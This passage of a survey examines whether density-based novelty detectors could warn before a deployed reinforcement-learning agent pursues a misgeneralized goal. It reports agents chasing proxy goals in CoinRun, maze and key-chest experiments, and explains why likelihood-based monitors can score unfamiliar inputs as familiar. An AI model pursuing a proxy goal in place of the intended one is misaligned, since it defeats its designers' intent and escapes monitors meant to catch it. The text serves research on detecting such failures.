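# Can density-based novelty detection warn before a deployed agent pursues the wrong goal?

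## What is a wrong-goal failure, and what would count as a warning?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Most research on it concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and gradually shifts toward actions that earn more reward. Researchers call the program an agent, and its learned rule for choosing actions a policy.

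The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

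The change from the training levels to the test levels is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use. Inputs from the new situations are out-of-distribution, or OOD. After a shift, an agent may stop doing anything sensible, which is a capability failure. In slides on the same work, Langosco and colleagues give a CoinRun example in which a change of contrast corrupts the picture the agent receives. Moving the coin causes a different failure. Moving right had coincided with getting the coin throughout training, and the agent learned to move right instead of to get the coin. A goal learned in place of the intended one is a proxy goal, and a shift under which the two goals call for different behaviour is a goal-relevant shift.

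One proposed safeguard is to monitor the agent's inputs and raise an alarm when they stop resembling the training data. Whether that could work depends on how these failures appear to an observer and how early an alarm has to come.

### The 2022 experiments

Langosco and colleagues trained their game-playing agents from raw pixels, by default on 100,000 procedurally generated levels. The levels' layouts varied widely, but this didn't prevent the failure because the coin's position never varied. When 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and more randomization helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

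Both groups found that the coin had little influence on the original agent, but they differ slightly on how completely the agent ignored it. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would still bump into it on the way to the wall. Their agent missed the coin a little less often than such an agent would. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

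It also took some work to identify the agent's goal, because its behaviour fit both "move right" and "run to the wall". Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and it did so all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent stood just short of the wall, so it had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions.

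Three further experiments varied the kind of proxy:

- **Maze I.** The agent is a mouse that earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which in training always lies in the upper right corner. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still goes to the corner. Here a little variety in training did not cure the problem. When the experimenters scattered the cheese over a region around the corner, the agent went on using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.
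- **Maze II.** The training goal is a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test mazes contain a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). This is a failure only if the designers wanted lines. Nothing in the training data settles whether they did.
- **Keys and Chests.** Each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns reward. Training mazes hold twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes hold twice as many keys as chests. The agent goes out of its way to collect all the keys before it opens the last chest, although half of them are useless to it. Sometimes it even tries to reach the keys shown in the inventory display at the corner of the screen.

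The shifts are quite different. The agent encounters an object it has never seen in Maze II, but only familiar objects in unfamiliar proportions in Keys and Chests.

### When is it the wrong goal, and when is it incompetence?

A low score in a new environment does not distinguish the two. Langosco and colleagues separate them by asking which of two stories better explains the agent's trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions it produced. In one story a goal-directed agent is pursuing some reward function R. In the other an unoptimized "device" is following some fixed rule d that maps observations to actions. Each story gets a probability by averaging over all the goals, or all the rules, that might be at work:

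p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η(R) and η(d) are prior weights for how plausible each goal or rule is before anyone has seen the trajectory. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ) on average over its trajectories.

They tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using trajectories constructed to imitate each kind of failure. For paths that headed to the goal's old position after it had moved, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower is a better fit), making the agent explanation far more likely. For paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start, the figures were 72 and 69, so the method classed them as device behaviour. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, and a sensible prior over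 goals is hard to specify, so in CoinRun and the mazes they inferred the goal from behaviour. Because the definition also requires the trajectory and the reward, it can be used to label test cases after a failure but not to warn of one beforehand.

Shah and colleagues give a broader definition that does not depend on reinforcement learning. In their definition, a model is capable of a task in some setting if quick tuning, such as a better prompt or a little extra training, would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with that task. The model does not need to represent a goal internally. The 2022 definition by Langosco and colleagues does not include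 the capability condition. If the coin sat on a ledge that the agent could never learn to reach, an agent that ran past it to the wall would satisfy the agent-and-device test, but Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure.

Shah and colleagues describe several wrong-goal failures. In one experiment, they gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown variables each, in which the model had to ask the user for the missing values. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was. In another, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulated negative reward, doing much worse than if it had moved at random. In a third, the experimenters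 left the environment unchanged, and the agent's own success produced the shift from training conditions. The agent had been trained in episodes of 25 steps, where it learned to collect shields against monsters. When left running for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields at the expense of the apples that earned reward. Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples give little idea of how common it is.

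### What later work adds

More varied training does not always prevent wrong-goal failures. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that domain randomization, the standard practice of training across randomly varied environments, still produced agents with wrong goals in grid worlds. Methods that focus training on environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score were more robust. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the underlying condition goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two goals produce the same behaviour on the training data but different behaviour elsewhere. It shows that training in an ambiguous environment may lead to goal misgeneralization.

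Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which goal an agent would pursue. They trained agents to reach an object in small mazes, where the object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Twelve agents learned a single goal, and 96 more learned a second goal after the first. Each agent then faced mazes with two objects, in all 276 pairings of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes absent from training. Training did not dictate these choices, but a single score per object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of held-out pairings, excluding near-ties.

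Shape usually influenced the agents' behaviour more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw in Maze II. But there were exceptions within the study, such as an agent trained on red diamonds that mostly chased red things. Looking over the training data therefore seems an unreliable way to guess which proxy an agent will learn.

History mattered too. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses kept a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, and crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone. Brown and Young account for this with a model in which the value of an object is

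v = φ · S w

where φ lists the object's features, w is a vector of ten numbers standing for what the agent has come to pursue, and S is a matrix for how strongly features register and how far they get confused with one another. Training on a goal shifts w in one direction until v for that goal reaches a fixed level, and then the shifting stops. If red already supplies much of the required value, the cross shape has little left to gain. With 57 fitted parameters shared across 298 agents (the original 108 plus others trained with distracting objects), the model brought the prediction error down from 0.37 for uniform guessing to 0.15. Fitting feature values to each agent separately, after seeing its choices, only brought it to 0.12.

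When two goals share a feature, reversing the order of the training stages can change which goal the agent pursues. The pooled training images are much the same either way, so a detector that uses only inputs and is fitted to those images would give the same score to the same new maze, even where one agent heads for the right object and the other does not. Brown and Young did not test detectors, however, and the problem is probably modest in practice, since a version of the model that ignores order predicts almost as well. The study also used one network design, one random seed per agent and very simple mazes.

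### The proposed safeguard

The idea of monitoring inputs is older than the problem. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important source of error in neural networks. Bishop described a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty and demonstrated it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. The approach uses a density, a function p(x) fitted to the training data that gives the amount of probability per unit of volume at an input x. (How modern networks compute one is a separate matter.) Inputs like the training data should get a high density and unfamiliar ones a low density, so the rule is a single comparison:

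raise an alarm if log p(x) < t

The operator picks the threshold t so that few ordinary inputs fall below it. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits Bishop with first proposing generative models for novelty detection, and adds that the early success may have been a coincidence or depended on a small number of input features.

The rule in effect assumes that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over everything the sensors could register. Zhang and Wischik (2022) explain in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that Bishop treated detection as a choice between two possible sources for an input, the training distribution and some other distribution. Nobody knows the other distribution, so Bishop took its density to be constant, which makes the comparison depend on p(x) alone. For images, inputs drawn from a constant density would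 be random patterns of pixels, and a CoinRun frame with the coin in the wrong place is very different from those.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) brought the general concern into AI safety in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wanted a system in unfamiliar conditions to perform well often, and to recognize when it was performing badly so that it could act conservatively or ask a person. They listed anomaly detection as a relevant field and discussed generative models of the data as one approach, but warned that these models are especially fragile when their assumptions are wrong. Most of their examples are errors of perception or skill, such as a speech recognizer that is highly confident in its mistakes on noisy audio. Their example of a cleaning robot that tries to wash an office pet with soap is closer to a wrong goal.

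Shah and colleagues also recommend monitoring deployed models for goal misgeneralization, ideally catching it before it becomes catastrophic, but they do not propose using density to do this. They suggest, among other things, keeping several models that all fit the training data and deferring to a human where the models disagree. A density does not measure goals directly, so it can help only if the change that separates the proxy from the intended goal also makes the input improbable before the agent acts on the difference.

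### How early is early enough?

In a CoinRun test level, the misplaced coin comes into view, then the agent passes it and reaches the wall. An alarm is a warning only if it comes after the coin is visible and before the agent passes it. Once the agent has passed the coin, it has already acted on the wrong goal, and the failure may or may not be reversible. An alarm raised before the coin is visible can't be a response to the coin, so it is a false alarm even if the agent later fails.

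This deadline matters because moving the coin changes the image in two places, the coin's new position and the now-bare end wall. The bare wall might be easier to detect, since every training level had a coin there. But unless the coin is near the end of the level, the agent sees the bare wall too late. The time available is also short. In a sample episode that Shah and colleagues describe, with the coin somewhere in the middle of the level, the agent is about to reach it by step 36. Brown and Young's mazes are easier for a detector because the whole maze is visible from the first step.

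Researchers usually report other measures. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detectors on reinforcement-learning agents, uses three that recur in this field. Each assumes that the detector gives every frame a score, with higher scores for more anomalous frames. For a density detector, the score is −log p(x).

- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random novel frame scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
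- **FPR95** is the share of familiar frames the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the novel ones.
- **Detection delay** is the number of steps from the start of the shift to the first alarm. Mittag and colleagues count a missed shift as an alarm at the last step of the episode.

Suppose five familiar frames score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and four novel frames score 4, 6, 7 and 9. The novel frame scores higher in 16 of the 20 possible pairs of a novel and a familiar frame, so the AUROC is 0.80. With only four novel frames, catching 95% means catching all four, so the threshold is 4. The familiar frames scoring 5 and 8 also set off the alarm at that threshold, so the FPR95 is 40%. A detector with a respectable AUROC can therefore interrupt ordinary play every two or three frames.

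Suppose the coin comes into view at step 20, the agent passes it at step 37, and the episode ends at the wall at step 80. An alarm at step 50 has a delay of 30 steps, measured from when the coin came into view, and is 13 steps too late. The mean delay doesn't show how many alarms came in time. If one episode has an alarm at step 22 and another has none, the delays are 2 and 60, counting the missing alarm's delay to the end of the episode, and the mean is 31. Two episodes with alarms at step 51 have the same mean, even though both alarms are too late and the one at step 22 was in time.

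AUROC has a similar weakness. Mittag and colleagues label every step after the onset of a shift as anomalous, but in this example only 17 of those 61 steps come before the agent passes the coin. A detector could get most of its AUROC from frames that come too late to serve as a warning. A CoinRun result is therefore hard to interpret as a warning unless it also includes the share of wrong-goal episodes in which the first alarm came after the coin appeared and before the agent passed it, at a stated false-alarm rate.

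## How does a generative model score novelty, and why can the score be backwards?

The alarm rule compares log p(x) with a threshold, so it needs a model that can compute a density for an input made of thousands of pixel values. A normalizing flow can do this exactly. It is an invertible neural network f that turns each input x into a point z = f(x) with the same number of values. Training adjusts f until the transformed data resemble draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The bell curve's density p_Z has a simple formula, and the density of x follows from it:

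log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

This is the change-of-variables formula. The p_Z term is high when f maps x near the centre of the bell curve. The determinant term, called the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. Where f spreads a small region over a large one, the small region holds all of the large region's probability, so the density is higher there.

When the input is a single number, the volume term is the logarithm of the slope of f. Suppose the data are positive numbers and the flow has learned f(x) = ln x, whose slope is 1/x.

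| x | z = ln x | Bell-curve density at z | Slope 1/x | Density p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | −1 | 0.242 | 2.72 | 0.658 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.399 | 1 | 0.399 |
| 2.72 | 1 | 0.242 | 0.37 | 0.089 |

The function f maps 0.37 and 2.72 to points equally far from the centre of the bell curve, but the density at 0.37 is more than seven times the density at 2.72 because f stretches the line near 0.37. The density at 0.37 is even higher than the density at 1, which f maps to the centre.

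Flows for images stack many simple steps whose volume terms are cheap to compute. In a common design, the affine coupling layer, some of the values pass through unchanged. A small network reads those values and computes a shift t and a scale s for each remaining value x, which becomes

y = (x + t) · exp(s)

The layer's volume term is the sum of its scales s. Training adjusts all the layers together to raise the average log p(x) of the training data.

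Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower score means a higher density. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a density spread evenly over all such images would score 8 bits per dimension. To set the alarm threshold, an operator scores familiar images that the model did not train on and chooses a value that perhaps 1% of them exceed.

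Other generative models compute likelihood differently. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts a probability for each pixel value from the pixels before it, and the product of these probabilities is the exact likelihood. A variational autoencoder generates an image from a hidden code. Computing the exact likelihood would require averaging over every possible code, so in practice the model gives an approximation, usually a lower bound. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its average error over many noise levels gives an approximate bound on the likelihood.

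### The reversal

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested these models on a seemingly easy case. They trained Glow, a flow built from coupling layers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then scored unseen CIFAR-10 photographs and images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits per image, which means Glow assigned them a higher likelihood than photographs of the kind it was trained on.

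The same thing happened with a flow trained on clothing pictures (FashionMNIST) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST). Flows trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large, varied photograph collection, also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than images of the kind they were trained on. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder showed the reversal too. The reversal was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows left it almost unchanged. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 scored an image of one constant colour at 0.589 bits per dimension (lower means more likely), which is better than the average for any of the sets of real photographs tested.

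A threshold on such a score flags ordinary photographs before house numbers. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020) measured an AUROC of 0.088, far worse than guessing, for Glow with CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar data and SVHN house numbers as the novel data. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC was 0.983. An operator therefore can't fix the detector by reversing the rule, because the right direction depends on which novel inputs appear.

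Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume term caused the reversal. When they split the likelihood into its two parts, images of house numbers were slightly further from the centre of the bell curve than CIFAR-10 photographs, as they should be, but their volume terms were much higher. They then built a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every input, and the reversal remained.

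For this constant-volume flow they found an explanation in the variances of the two datasets. If familiar and novel images have the same mean, a second-order approximation gives

average log p(novel) − average log p(familiar) ≈ ½ Tr[C (Σ_novel − Σ_familiar)]

Here each Σ is a covariance matrix, which describes how the pixel values vary, and C describes how log p curves around the shared mean. For the constant-volume flow, the density decreases with distance from the mean, so the dataset with less variance gets the higher likelihood. That dataset is SVHN, which has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 but less variance in all three colour channels.

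A one-dimensional example reproduces the effect. Suppose the model is a standard normal distribution, and the novel inputs also have mean 0 but a standard deviation of only 0.5. The novel inputs cluster where the density is highest, so on average they get a higher likelihood than the data the model describes. The approximation is crude, and the sign of the result holds only for constant-volume flows. Still, Nalisnick and colleagues used it to predict that making images greyer, which shrinks their variance, would raise their likelihood, and they confirmed this on ordinary Glow.

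### What does a flow learn about its training images?

The variance account predicts which images will score well, but it doesn't explain why a flexible network learns such a density. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that training evaluates the density only at the training images. They prove that for any bounded density there is another that matches it on every training image and is arbitrarily high on any finite set of other images. Both densities fit the training data equally well, and which one a network learns depends on its design.

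Training a coupling layer rewards large scales s, since their sum is the volume term. But a large s also multiplies x + t, which pushes the result away from the centre of the bell curve unless x + t is close to 0. So an image gets a high likelihood when −t is a good prediction of each pixel value x. The network that computes t usually sees the neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in almost any picture, so a network that has learned to predict clothing from them can also predict digits. Kirichenko and colleagues looked at the intermediate outputs of RealNVP, another coupling-layer flow, and found that it predicted pixels from their neighbours in this way. The scales were largest in backgrounds and other patches of even colour.

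The experimenters also tested the mechanism by narrowing the networks inside the coupling layers so that these could no longer copy local detail. A flow trained on clothing then gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. The same change helped a flow trained on faces, though it still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces. A lack of capacity is not the cause, because flows could separate the datasets when the experimenters explicitly trained them to lower the likelihood of the other dataset.

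Schirrmeister and colleagues measured how much of the likelihood comes from such local detail. They took the difference between each pixel and the mean of the 3-by-3 patch around it, and scored images by how common their differences were. This score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihoods. They also combined the amplitudes of one image's spatial frequencies with the phases of another's. The mixture looks like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases. Glow networks trained separately on CIFAR-10, on SVHN and on a much broader image collection ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96, so the ranking hardly depended on which images a network had been trained on.

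In one comparison from the same work, the model that fitted its data worse was better at detecting novelty. A version of Glow without convolutions, the operations that process an image in local patches, fitted clothing images much worse than the ordinary version, at 4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9. But it detected digits with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.15 for the ordinary version.

### Bad fit or simple input?

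CIFAR-10 has no category for house numbers, so a model that gives them a high density seems to have learned its training distribution incorrectly. Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that this misfit is the most likely cause of the reversal. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain that this argument has an implication for cases where familiar and novel images never overlap. A perfect model would then give novel images a density of zero, and the detector would flag all of them. Real models don't behave this way, so poor fit must be part of the problem.

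Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also concluded more generally that no detector is guaranteed to beat chance without some assumption about what the novel inputs will be like. A detector that flags 5% of familiar inputs flags only inputs that fall in a particular set. If a novel source only produces inputs outside that set, the detector misses all of them.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem put more weight on the simplicity of the novel images. They start from a standard identity for the average log-likelihood that a model P_θ gives to inputs from a source Q:

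average log p_θ(x) = −KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − H(Q)

KL(Q ‖ P_θ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when the model describes Q badly. H(Q), the entropy of Q, measures how varied its output is. Only the divergence measures unfamiliarity. If the novel source has much lower entropy than the training data, the model can assign it a higher likelihood despite describing it worse.

Suppose half of a robot's camera frames in training show a blank wall, and the other half are spread evenly over 1,000 different scenes. A perfect model gives the blank wall a probability of 1/2, which scores 1 bit, and each scene a probability of 1/2,000, which scores about 11 bits. Ordinary operation averages about 6 bits per frame. If the camera jams and shows only the blank wall, every frame scores 1 bit. No threshold on single frames will catch this fault without also flagging all 1,000 ordinary scenes. A better model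 won't help, because blank frames were common in training.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, but the figures that Nalisnick and colleagues published allow a rough estimate. A flow trained on SVHN scored unseen house numbers at 2.057 bits per dimension, which can serve as an estimate of SVHN's entropy. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 scored the same images at 2.389. The difference of 0.332, or about 1,000 bits per image, estimates the divergence, so the CIFAR-10 flow does penalize house numbers for being unfamiliar. But the same method puts the entropy of CIFAR-10 photographs at 3.464, about 1.4 bits per dimension higher than SVHN's, and this difference outweighs the penalty by a factor of about four.

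On this estimate, the reversal requires both explanations. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would presumably penalize a house number by far more than 1,000 bits, possibly by enough to cancel the difference in entropy. The flow's reliance on local detail keeps the penalty small, so the simpler images score as less novel. With the jammed camera, however, the score is reversed even when the model fits perfectly.

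Another explanation involves an image's local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which it can vary while remaining the same kind of image. Images that can vary in only a few directions occupy very little volume, so even a small amount of probability gives them a high density. For example, suppose a model spreads 99% of its probability evenly over an interval of length 1 and the other 1% evenly over an interval of length 0.001. The density is 0.99 in the long interval and 10 in the short one, although the model would produce an input from the short one only 1% of the time. Kamkari and colleagues (2024) use local intrinsic dimension to measure an image's simplicity, and set one threshold on it and another on the likelihood. To address the gap between density and probability, Nalisnick and colleagues had earlier proposed checking whether an input lies where the model's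 own samples usually fall, in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019).

### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, assume a perfect density model and ask whether low density would then indicate an anomaly. Their argument uses the change-of-variables formula on which flows are based. If an invertible function transforms every input, no information is lost, so an anomalous input should still be anomalous afterwards. But its density changes with the volume term in that formula.

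Take data from a standard normal distribution. The density is 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.00013 at x = 4, so a density detector would flag 4 long before 0. Now describe each number by the share of the distribution that lies below it, u = F(x). The number 0 becomes 0.5, and 4 becomes 0.99997. The slope of F at any point is p(x) itself, so the density in the new coordinate is

p(x) / F′(x) = p(x) / p(x) = 1

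Replacing each number with its cumulative probability makes the density 1 everywhere. The two numbers are just as distinguishable as before, but they now have the same density, so no density threshold can separate them. The same method works in any number of dimensions if we replace each coordinate in turn with its cumulative probability given the coordinates before it.

Le Lan and Dinh also show that changing coordinates can give the density almost any values. For any score s(x) that stays above some positive constant, one coordinate can be stretched so that its slope with respect to the original coordinate is p(x)/s(x). Dividing p(x) by this slope gives s(x) as the new density. With a suitable s, the anomalies become the densest points. Densities can still be rearranged when the overall distribution is fixed in advance, because in two or more dimensions there is always a map that leaves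 the distribution unchanged but exchanges the densities of two chosen points. So even if a network's internal features follow a standard bell curve, unusual inputs may not lie at its edges.

They also built an example with ordinary pixel colours. Nearly all the pixels in a picture are shades of black, a few are white, and fewer still are a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as odd. But the black shades cover a region of colour space a thousand times larger than the white shades do, so black and white have the same density, about 0.001. A perfect density model would score only the dark grey, at 0.0001, as anomalous.

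The argument has limits. Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely choose coordinates to defeat a detector, although cameras and image processing transform the data for reasons unrelated to novelty. They also assume that the training density is above zero everywhere. A smooth change of coordinates multiplies the density by a positive number, so an input with zero density would still have zero density afterward. They reply that the slightest random noise makes any two image collections overlap. The proof also covers only continuous inputs. A video game can display only finitely many frames, and re-describing a frame doesn't change its probability. The jammed camera is a problem for frame probabilities too, so the entropy argument is the more direct threat for an agent that plays a game.

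Le Lan and Dinh show that a detector's success in pixel coordinates depends on an unstated assumption about anomalies, though they do not show that it must fail there. One remedy is to divide the density by a second density for the expected anomalies, because the volume terms introduced by a change of coordinates then cancel.

### Does a better model detect better?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that there is no reason to expect detection to improve as generative models do, which would mean that misfit is not the whole problem. An operator wants to know the probability that x came from another source. By Bayes' rule, that depends on the ratio p(x | novel) / p(x), and p(x) is only the denominator.

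Their simplest example draws familiar numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel numbers from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The model is also a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so only its mean μ has to be chosen. The best fit is μ = 0, and the detector then flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, with an AUROC of about 0.86. If μ is moved far into the negative numbers, the model fits the data very badly, but its density now falls steadily from left to right across the data. The detector therefore flags large numbers, and the AUROC rises to about 0.92, the highest any score can reach here. The badly fitted model does better because its density happens to be lower on the side where the novel numbers lie. If they were centred on −2 instead, its AUROC would be about 0.08, while the well-fitted model would still score 0.86.

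Real models show a similar mismatch. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 photographs. The flows that fitted the faces worst were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point, AUROC fell as the fit improved. They also fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the internal features of an image classifier. As they deliberately worsened the mixture's fit, it got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar ImageNet-style pictures.

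They also tested the Diffusion Transformer, a newer image generator trained on ImageNet, using the diffusion loss to score each image. This score detected iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals fairly well but failed badly on a collection of textures. When they added noise to the texture images, the model often restored the images accurately even though it had never trained on them. Coupling layers succeed with unfamiliar pixels in much the same way, which suggests that flows are not the only models that rely on local detail.

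A model that has learned the right categories can still give misleading novelty scores. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of breeds gives every dog a much higher novelty score than any cat. That difference is irrelevant to an operator who wants to catch pictures of other animals, so how detailed the model's categories should be depends on what the operator is trying to catch.

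### Tables and short state vectors

Almost all of this evidence comes from images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) examined tables, where each input is a row of measurements. They used all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard collection for anomaly detection. For each dataset, they trained a simple flow called NICE on half of the normal rows, then scored the other half together with the anomalies.

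The flow's plain likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.858, higher than any of the 13 other detectors Kim and colleagues tried (the runner-up reached 0.836). It fell below 0.5 on only one of the 47 datasets, where it scored 0.465 and more than half of the other detectors were also below 0.5. No dataset met the paper's formal criterion for a reversal, which requires most of the other detectors to beat the flow and even the narrowest of those wins to exceed a set margin. This criterion is hard to meet, because one detector that barely beats the flow is enough to rule out a reversal. The AUROC results are better evidence that reversals are rare on these datasets. However, the experimenters chose each method's settings to give the highest average AUROC over the same datasets, and an operator waiting for an unknown shift has no labelled anomalies to tune on.

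They give two reasons why results on tables differ from those on images. The first is that tables have fewer dimensions, mostly under 100 in ADBench. They prove that, under certain independence assumptions, if the familiar data have sufficiently higher entropy than the novel data, a lower bound on the gap between the two average log-likelihoods becomes more negative in proportion to the number of dimensions. To test this, they reduced images to fewer, roughly independent values. With CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories) as the familiar data and SVHN as the novel data, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 values to 0.349 with 30. The score was therefore still backwards at 30 values, which is fewer than many tables have.

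The other reason is that the columns of a table are less strongly related to one another than pixels are. Kim and colleagues divided each dataset's intrinsic dimension by its number of columns or pixel values. The ratio was at most 2% for four image collections and between 39% and 81% for four example tables. Earlier results support this explanation over one based only on the number of values. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced images with 1,792 features from a pretrained classifier, which is still more than half the original number of pixel values. Flows then gave familiar data a higher average likelihood than unfamiliar data in every pairing they tried.

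Some agents observe something closer to a table row than to an image. A robot controller, for example, may receive a few dozen joint angles and speeds. It is reasonable to infer that density scores would be less prone to reversal for such a controller, but Kim and colleagues tested no agents. Two things could weaken that inference. The joints of a moving body are mechanically linked, so their readings may be more strongly related than the columns of a typical table. The jammed camera's problem can also occur with short inputs. A stalled robot sends nearly constant readings, and if it often stood still in training, those readings will have a high density.

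A short state vector could also make a wrong-goal shift much easier to detect. Suppose CoinRun gave its agent a list of numbers that included the distance from the coin to the end wall. That distance never varied in the original training levels, so a density fitted to them would have a sharp peak at one value, and moving the coin would produce a value far outside that peak. But the list would include the distance only if a designer put it there, and a designer who thought to include it might well have noticed that it never changed.

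## Do typicality, complexity and likelihood-ratio corrections repair the score?

Raw likelihood tends to be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones when the unfamiliar images are simpler, and researchers have proposed many corrections since 2019. Some flag inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. Others compare the likelihood with that of a second model, which is used in place of p(x | novel), the term in Bayes' rule that a plain density leaves out.

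Nearly all the tests use small images and treat one dataset as familiar and another as novel. For example, CIFAR-10 → SVHN means the model was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on SVHN house numbers.

### The typical set

In many dimensions, the densest point of a distribution can be a place where samples never fall. Take a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Its log-density at a point z is

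log p(z) = constant − ½‖z‖²

where ‖z‖ is the distance from the origin, so the density is highest at the origin. But a sample's squared distance is a sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that average 1 each. The sum comes to about 3,072, which puts the sample about √3,072 ≈ 55 from the origin. This distance has a standard deviation of only 0.7, so nearly every sample lies between 53 and 58.

The origin is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats denser than a typical point (a nat is a unit of log-probability equal to about 1.44 bits). In practice, though, no sample will land near it, because the much larger volume at a radius of about 55 outweighs the difference in density.

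The thin shell where the samples fall is the typical set. More generally, an input is typical if its −log p is close to the distribution's average, which is the entropy. For this normal distribution, −log p has a standard deviation of about 39 nats, and the origin is 39 standard deviations below the average. A detector that flags only low densities would not flag it.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick and colleagues conjecture that the same thing causes the reversal in image models. A flow trained on clothing pictures gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, but the flow never generates one. Whether this is the main cause is disputed. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that certain energy-based models, another type of generative model, do give these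 outliers lower likelihoods, which would be surprising if the shape of high-dimensional distributions were the whole explanation.

### Testing a batch for typicality

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the idea into a test for a batch of M inputs:

1. Train the model, but hold back some familiar images for validation.
2. Average −log p over the training images to get an estimate Ĥ of the entropy. (Averaging over the model's own samples gave markedly worse detection.)
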